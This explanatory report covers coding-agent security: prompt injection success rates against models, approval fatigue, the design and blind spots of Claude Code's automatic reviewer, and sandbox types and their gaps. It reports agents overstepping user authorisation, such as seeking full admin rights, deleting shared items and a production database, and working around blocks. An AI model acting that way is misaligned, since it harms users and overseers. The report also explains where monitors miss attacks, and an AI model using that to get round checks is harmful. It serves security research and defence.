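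OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away. Companies have never made their staff immune to this, so they limit how much damage one deceived employee can do. Applying the same approach to agents leads to much the same advice as David C's.

Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, made the boldest claim when she said in summer 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes her and her colleague Thariq Shihipar, who suggested that Anthropic should have titled its results "defeating the lethal trifecta". A very low attack success rate would not contradict David C, who says only that some risk will remain. The practical disagreement is over how much risk remains,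 which tests can partly answer.

### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI companies. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's final message. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate in coding tasks was 2.51%.

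These conditions partly favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But each attempt lasted only one turn, so an attacker could not adapt while the agent worked. The rates also include every failed experiment by inexperienced participants, which may partly explain why the rates are so far below the 79% for malicious bug reports.

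Throughout the competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and no model became immune after people had tried the obvious ideas. Repeated attempts also helped in other tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack beat that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Schneier quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for the newer Opus 5, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

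If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this formula gives about 38% within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured figure. For Opus 4.5, it gives 99% within 100 attempts. Repeated attempts therefore help attackers less than they would under that assumption, probably because almost every attempt fails in some situations while attempts succeed easily in others. An agent with a low average attack success rate may still be easy to deceive on a few of an employer's tasks.

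The risk also depends on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's attack success rates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in a restricted coding setting to 78.6% for an agent controlling a screen, after as many as 200 attempts. A company that relied on the coding figure would badly underestimate its risk if its staff also let the agent use a browser.

Tests with human attackers may understate the risk from automated ones. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and tried it on scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

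### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best result so far for any coding agent comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers used the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026 and ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

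| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, with an automatic reviewer | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, without extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, with an automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The bypass figure suggests that the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the reviewer had little to catch. The reviewer made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) still succeeded.

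The test's design limits the comparison. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. This probably affected OpenAI's result more, because OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

A more important limit is that the testers tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not among those reported. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, so attacks tuned on a Claude model can still be a demanding test for competitors' models. The results are weaker evidence of how Anthropic's newest models would fare against an attacker who studied them and revised the attack after each failure.

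Even for attacks of this kind, the true success rate may be above zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, it could be as high as about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level, despite there being no successes. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

Willison responded that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says ran malicious code through Opus 5 in auto mode 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first presented it as a failure to resist prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never obeyed planted instructions and the attack had exploited its working environment. The attack therefore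 doesn't contradict the earlier result of zero, but it shows that an outsider's files could still lead an agent in this mode to run malicious code.

*Exploit Brief*, from the research organisation AI Now Institute, contradicts the optimistic reading more directly. The institute used prompt injection to run its own code through both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review mode. The models it deceived included Sonnet 5, which had never failed in the Trajectory Labs test. The demonstration does not establish a general failure rate, but it shows that the rate is above zero.

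### Do low rates remove this reason to refuse?

These results weaken the case for refusing coding agents altogether. An attacker has to get the agent to read their text and usually has to guess what tools and files it has, which the competition's participants did not have to do. Nobody has good figures on how often criminals try. For an agent that works on public code and has no valuable credentials, a success rate well below 1% may be a smaller risk than others the company already accepts.

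The rates are much less reassuring where a single success would be intolerable. An attacker can buy the same product, practise privately until an attack works and then plant only that version, so the victim would have no failed attempts to detect. This preparation would often work, because in the Gray Swan data, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time when the researchers repeated them on the same model. In June 2026, after some 6,000 attempts had failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) still advised against any production system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

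The remaining reason to refuse access applies more to a combination of permissions than to a product. Ines's employer could let her agent read customers' bug reports on a machine without credentials, or let it use credentials while it reads only what colleagues have written. The employer would still have good reason to refuse an unattended agent that reads strangers' text, holds the database password and can reach any address on the internet, even if that agent had passed all 720 attempts.

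## Does approving each action keep an agent safe?

Approval prompts protect a user only if the user reads them. In the largest test so far, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands they were shown. A second AI model acting as an automatic reviewer stopped most of the same commands, but outside researchers found ordinary-sounding tasks on which it missed most of the unsafe actions.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

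A long session in Claude Code's Manual mode can produce dozens of approval prompts, nearly all for harmless steps such as running tests. After forty harmless requests in a row, a user expects the next one to be harmless too and reads it less carefully. Security researchers call this "approval fatigue".

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' requests for approval. One said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster", and another found reading the requests exhausting. Of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions in a follow-up survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who have become less careful is probably higher, because few people like to admit carelessness.

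Approval prompts are often uninformative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a written plan or a comparison of a file before and after a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but starts a setup script, so approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports that paper examines, 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information to decide.

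Developers who carefully review an agent's code aren't much better at reviewing its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

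Developers who knew about the risks reported reviewing actions less closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and cannot show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives employers little reason to expect a security briefing to make staff read approval prompts.

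People do pay attention again when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. They were judging finished code rather than requests for permission, but the same problem probably affects permission prompts even more, because a dangerous command normally shows no sign of failure until after someone has approved it.

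### What the approval rates show

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is a written outline of the work, which the agent submits for approval before carrying it out.

The 97% figure by itself is weak evidence about safety. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a dangerous command, a user who read every prompt and made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of them, while a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

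The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users do push back when they have something to read and disagree with. But it doesn't show that they check plans for danger. A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it because they dislike the design or wanted less work done. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little because the agent has not started, whereas denying a command may stall a half-finished job. Salerno and colleagues likewise distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach, and recommend that products let users do either.

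### The test with 1,053 people

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

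The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, which blocked 937, or 89%. Both blocked 137 of the commands, the reviewer alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

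A company that used both checks and let either one stop a command would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of 6.

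Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, because even near the start testers approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands.

### Would fewer prompts help?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to examine what happens when a company sends more and more actions to a tiring person. The person's reliability after *n* requests is

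max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the person can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the person catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and reaches the minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult actions. When the person had to review all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When a model sent only 64% of the actions to the person, 42% got through, even though the model wrongly allowed some itself. The unnecessary requests had used up attention that the person needed for the dangerous ones.

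Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The curve is also too generous, because it starts at perfect reliability, whereas Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. The simulation gives a reason to avoid pointless prompts, but a company can't use it to decide how many to keep.

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Most of them allowed an unrequested call to the airport, which seems harmless, but they blocked 68% of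 the other six.

Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain words, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user had not asked for. Anthropic's testers saw commands, and only one in a whole session was dangerous. So Yan's better result doesn't show that people would catch a rare bad command late in a working day.

For another 44 of Yan's participants, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of the unrequested ones. This group blocked slightly less than the group that saw all 18 prompts, so shortening an already short list didn't make people more careful.

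### How the automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's auto mode, routine steps such as reading files and searching code run without review. The reviewer checks most actions that could do more harm, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It judges what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. Under its instructions, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

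Anthropic gives the reviewer the user's messages and the actions the agent has requested. It withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, because that is where an attacker's instructions would appear. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the reviewer then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

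This design can leave the reviewer without information it needs. If a user says "cancel my job", the reviewer doesn't get the list of jobs the agent consulted, so it may not be able to check whether the job the agent picked belongs to that user. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few facts about the environment, such as whether code is about to go to a public or private repository.

The check has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage goes through the same information step by step before the action is allowed or blocked. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

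When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops. In one case at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the action because it didn't match the request.

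### How often it makes mistakes

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026.

| What Anthropic tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Without the second stage, the reviewer would block about one harmless action in twelve, and users might well switch it off.

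The 17% comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also lacks overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

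Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the reviewer over two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. The share of all the attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of that gain could have come from fitting the reviewer to the attacks Apollo had shared, so Apollo also kept a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks. The 7% doesn't apply to everyday use, because Apollo designed these attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

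The security newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes a more basic objection from Willison, who distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is "non-deterministic by nature". A model may judge the same action differently each time, while an ordinary file permission produces the same result every time.

### An independent test with a much worse result

In spring 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested the reviewer on tasks where the limits of the user's permission were hard to judge. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and whether they concerned a test or production system. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

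The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items that the user's permission did not cover. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). The researchers estimate that the rate for tasks of this kind is between 74% and 87%.

The result differs from Anthropic's 17% partly because the researchers also counted unsafe actions that the reviewer never checked. There were 51 of these, all exempt from review because the product classes them as routine. Of the 91 unsafe actions it did check, the reviewer allowed 64, or 70%, which is still about four times Anthropic's rate.

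Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. Anthropic used overeager actions from ordinary work, where the agent had often done something conspicuous. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items with similar names side by side. The commands to cancel the user's job and a colleague's job look almost the same, and the facts that distinguish them often appear only in tool output that the reviewer doesn't receive. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned in March that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment, and the stress test combined both conditions.

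As well as letting unsafe actions through, the reviewer blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked, compared with 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. It caught more unsafe actions on requests involving production systems, but its false alarms also rose steeply. For restarting services, the reviewer raised the share of tasks completed safely from 44% to 59%, but across all four kinds of task the share rose only from 30% to 33%.

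Ji and colleagues state that their figure and Anthropic's are not directly comparable. They tested one model, Sonnet 4.6, on artificial tasks and ran each request once, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. The 81% therefore does not measure the share of dangerous actions missed in normal use. It is a warning for companies whose staff give agents vague instructions on shared systems, where a colleague's files or jobs may have names similar to the intended ones.

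*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, points to another limitation. The same clean-up command can remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file in the project. In the paper's test of auto mode on 682 risky tasks, with another company's models as both agent and reviewer, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm. The same agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks with no approval at all, but that run did not use Claude Code, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference.

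The researchers then replaced the reviewer in Claude Code with their own system, Caper, and kept the models the same. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project without internet access, then a model judges the resulting changes. If they are unacceptable, Caper discards them. Harm fell to 10.0% of tasks. These researchers were also testing their own invention, and Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the copy, such as a deletion on a remote server.

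### How far to trust Anthropic's comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and auto mode lets customers run it for longer without interruption. Anthropic also designed the study, chose what to publish and used the results to justify making auto mode the default on most individual and team plans. A difference as large as 89% against 13.6% shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but outsiders should repeat the test. The published account doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. Without those figures, readers can compare how well people and the reviewer catch dangerous commands, but not how well they distinguish them from harmless ones.

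The testers were also not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, and may recognise the name of a production server that a tester wouldn't. But people who know they are being evaluated may also pay more attention than usual. It's unclear which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular team.

Anthropic's evidence from real work avoids this problem but has another. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval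 and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed. People may prefer manual approval for risky work on live systems, which would raise the harm rate in that mode even if the prompts helped. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged many auto mode sessions for attempts the reviewer had blocked, those sessions would lower auto mode's harm rate without showing what happened in unflagged sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't rule out either explanation.

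The evidence shows only that, for frequent, routine commands, an automatic reviewer is probably safer than a typical user clicking through prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured what people usually do, not what careful review can achieve. The results also don't transfer to every product. According to Wu, Chen and colleagues, when the default sandbox is on, the comparable reviewer in Codex checks only requests that go beyond the agent's workspace.

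### Where careful human review still belongs

Even in the August announcement, Anthropic advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Human review is most useful when the decision depends on something an automated check cannot see, such as who owns a job or whether a customer still needs an old file. Reviewers also need to see more than a one-line command. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several alternatives to yes-or-no prompts, including reviewing plans before execution, flagging irreversible actions and letting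 people modify a proposed action.

Ines, the developer at the insurance company, would then not need to approve every test run. She could read the agent's plan for the web form and leave routine commands to the automatic reviewer. If the work required a change to the claims database, a colleague who knows it well could check which records the change would affect and whether a working backup exists. This colleague might see two requests a week instead of two hundred a day, and would not be rushing to finish the web form.

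Experienced users seem to move towards watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, rather than approving every action. Resilient Cyber, summarising Anthropic's usage data, reports that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching works for mistakes that unfold slowly or can be undone. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. Preventing that kind of loss requires careful review before the action runs, or a credential that doesn't permit it.

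## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it cost?

Unlike an approval prompt or an automatic reviewer, a sandbox doesn't depend on a correct judgment about each action. Its protection depends on its settings, and the defaults often let an agent read far more than its task needs. Under strict settings, agents complete fewer tasks, and the tasks cost more money.

### Files, network and privileges

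A sandbox limits which files an agent can read and which it can change, and most products set these two limits separately. It also limits which outside network addresses the agent can contact, and it stops the agent from acting as the computer's administrator, who can install software for every user and switch off protections.

A gap in one of a sandbox's limits can undo another. For example, an agent with administrator rights may be able to remove the rule that blocks its network access.

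### Four ways to build one

The lightest sandbox uses restrictions in the laptop's operating system. The kernel, the core program that controls access to files, memory and the network, blocks requests that break the rules. The agent can still use the developer's real files and usual tools. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* gives the need for this access as a reason OpenAI did not run Codex in Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual computer with stronger isolation.

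OpenAI's first Windows sandbox shows how such restrictions can fail. It changed settings so that common programs sent their network traffic to a dead address. But a program could ignore those settings and connect directly, so Wiesen calls the block "advisory". The current version runs the agent's commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account from the internet. Setup now requires administrator rights, which the first version did not need.

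A container gives programs their own view of files and the network but shares the computer's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so an attacker inside it has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the real computer. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a small virtual machine for running agents on Macs, therefore considers containers weaker. It doesn't rank the Mac's built-in restrictions, because the comparison depends on the kind of attack expected.

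Stronger isolation usually takes more work. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter sandbox for Linux, points out that starting a container or small virtual machine can take disproportionate effort for a command that runs for 50 milliseconds. The table combines comparisons from *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*.

| Sandbox | Strength | Setup and upkeep |
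|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on the laptop | Shares the laptop's kernel. May cover only some of the agent's tools. | Low |
| Container | Shares the kernel. A shared folder or a badly chosen setting can expose the laptop. | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | Has its own kernel. A flaw in the virtualisation software could still expose the laptop. | High: it needs memory, and someone has to update a second operating system |
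| Remote machine | Keeps the agent off the laptop altogether. | Almost none if a provider runs it, otherwise the company's own work |

The type of sandbox doesn't determine how much the agent can do inside it. Nagashima gives agents full administrator rights within a virtual machine so that they can install compilers and repair broken software without asking. The machine has a firewall that keeps the agent away from other devices on the local network, but the agent's administrator rights let it switch the firewall off. A network limit that the agent can't switch off has to be enforced from outside the virtual machine.

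### Eleven agents compared

Some products include one of these kinds of sandbox, and others have no sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, mostly in versions from July 2026.

| Isolation in the product | Agents |
|---|---|
| Substantial | Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands |
| Optional, or dependent on where the user runs it | Claude Code, Hermes, Mini-SWE-Agent |
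| None built in | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

Codex and Gemini CLI include restrictions for Mac, Linux and Windows. OpenHands can run its work in containers or on remote machines. The Claude Code entry relies on a source snapshot from March 2026, but Anthropic's documentation from October still describes its sandbox as off by default. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that passes coding tasks to other agents, so its place in the table is weak evidence about coding products.

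A large, popular product doesn't necessarily include a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and no operating-system isolation of its own. It can run commands in a container or on another machine, but if the user runs them locally, only its rules about dangerous commands limit them. OpenCode's code uses the word "sandbox" for a separate working copy of a project, which is not a barrier. An employer should ask a vendor exactly what its sandbox blocks.

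Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose, arguing in the documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That risk is real, since a user who sees that a sandbox is on may assume it covers everything the agent does. But Pi runs its built-in tools with all the user's permissions unless the user adds an extension, so disclosing the lack of a sandbox protects only users who read the documentation and act on it.

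### One task inside a sandbox

Suppose that Ines, the developer at the insurance company, turns on Claude Code's sandbox before asking the agent to fix the claims form. The repair needs a small package that checks dates. She uses Manual mode and leaves the other settings alone. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is what would happen to the agent's commands.

| What a command tries to do | Result |
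|---|---|
| Read the website's code | Succeeds |
| Read last month's claims spreadsheet in the downloads folder | Succeeds |
| Read a file that holds a key to company servers | Succeeds, unless someone has listed the file as protected |
| Change the form's code | Succeeds |
| Change a file elsewhere in Ines's home folder | Fails |
| Download the date package | Succeeds once Ines approves the site |
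| Connect to the claims database for a test | Usually fails, because most database programs don't use the sandbox's route to the network |
| Upload the spreadsheet to an unfamiliar site | Waits for Ines, and fails if she refuses |
| Upload the spreadsheet to a site she has already approved | Succeeds, if the site accepts it |

The sandbox restricts changing files much more than reading them. By default, a command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Only the network limit stops the command from sending out what it reads, and that limit checks the destination but not the contents. Anthropic warns that approving a broad address such as github.com may let data out, since anyone can have an account there.

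The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages are outside it, and local MCP servers run with Ines's full access. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine isolates all of these together.

When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code names the blocked site in the result it returns to the agent. The agent may then retry the command outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, Ines sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed", and in auto mode the automatic reviewer decides whether to allow the retry. In bypass mode, the retry runs immediately, and even commands inside the sandbox can contact sites that nobody has approved. With these settings, the sandbox therefore gives little protection in bypass mode, where it is most needed. Administrators can disable the retry and lock the list of approved sites.

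Codex has stricter default network settings. Its commands can also read almost any file and write only in the project, but they have no internet access unless the user allows it, so the date package would be the first thing to fail. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex handles this by downloading packages in a setup phase with network access, then removing any secrets and running the agent offline by default. This suits a project with a known list of packages, but an agent that later needs another one has to do without it unless someone has enabled internet access.

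Claude Code can also hide a credential from commands that need to use it. The command gets only a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved sites. An attacker who stole the placeholder could not log in with it. On a Mac, this doesn't work for credentials stored in files, so Claude Code blocks access to those instead.

### What a sandbox cannot stop

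Hiding a credential doesn't prevent the agent from misusing it. If a token allows deletion and the sandbox allows contact with the service, a deletion command looks like any other permitted request. The harm at PocketOS and in Amazon's Kiro outage was done with valid credentials, and a sandbox that allowed the same requests would not have prevented it.

Nagashima assumes that an attacker may take over the whole virtual machine and steal any token inside it. Deleting the machine afterwards doesn't cancel a stolen token, so the owner has to do that separately. He recommends short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. He also recommends spending caps for paid services, because a budget alert doesn't stop the spending.

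Bad code leaves the sandbox when someone accepts it. Ines's agent could write a form that exposes customers' names while working inside its permitted folder. Once she approves the change and the company releases it, the code runs with the website's permissions. Claude Code's sandbox protects some files that could cause trouble later if the agent changed them, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes to the repository. It can't protect the code the agent has to edit, so someone still has to review that code before using it.

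Data inside a sandbox also remains exposed. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment contains. Running an agent in a virtual machine that holds a customer database protects the rest of the laptop but not the database. Nagashima therefore keeps each project in its own virtual machine, so that a break-in exposes only one project's data. His software doesn't enforce this separation, so the user has to maintain it.

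### What strict limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much restrictions interfere with an agent's work. Their test, Boundary-Bench, released in August 2026, adds restrictions to the 89 command-line tasks of an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Many of the tasks involve installing or building software. The researchers tested 12 agents, each combining one model with one harness, and ran each task three times at three levels:

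- **Control:** the agent has administrator rights, can write anywhere and has open network access.
- **Non-root:** the agent loses administrator rights, but the file and network limits stay off.
- **Strictest level:** the agent has no way to regain administrator rights, can write only in a few folders and can reach only 205 approved addresses, plus the one its own harness needs.

This made 9,612 runs in total. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through ordinary error messages. Even the strictest sandbox level did not restrict reading, so the results don't show how keeping data secret from an agent would affect its work.

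All twelve agents did worse under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Five of the agents illustrate the range.

| Agent | Success, control | Success, strictest | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 65.2% | 35% |
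| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | 21% |

Some of this loss was unavoidable. The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible, six because they required changes in protected system folders and one because it needed a file from a blocked site. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 had a permitted solution. On those 82 tasks, the agents' scores still fell by between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

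Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in the agents' success rate. On the 82 solvable tasks, the average fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost those rights, and to 65.1% when the network, file and remaining privilege limits were added. This suggests that an employer who limits network access may lose less completed work than expected, at least if the approved list includes the usual sources of software.

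The losses were also predictable from whether the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before introducing a sandbox, a company could do a similar check by running its normal build and tests inside it. If they work, an agent will probably have little trouble. If they fail, the company can fix the environment before paying for an agent to work in it.

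### Why the most successful agent under restriction paid most

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose by far the most, probably because it kept trying when blocked. Agents in general rarely stopped early when blocked, and most of the added failures were runs that ran out of time. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs of another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on two tasks and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds, such as building tools from source code because the agent could not install them normally. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

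Workarounds help only when a permitted solution exists. According to the published costs, about 60% of Grok 4.5's extra spending went to the seven tasks that the policy made impossible. Attempting all seven once cost about $1.28 without restrictions and $47.85 under the strictest policy. On the 82 solvable tasks, its cost rose by 68%, still the largest increase of any agent, but its success rate fell by only 2.4 points.

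Grok 4.5's small loss depends on the harness as well as the model. When the researchers ran the model in Codex's harness, its cost rose by 98% and it lost 13.9 points. A spending limit for each task would reduce the waste. Telling the agent in advance what it cannot reach might help too, but the researchers didn't test that.

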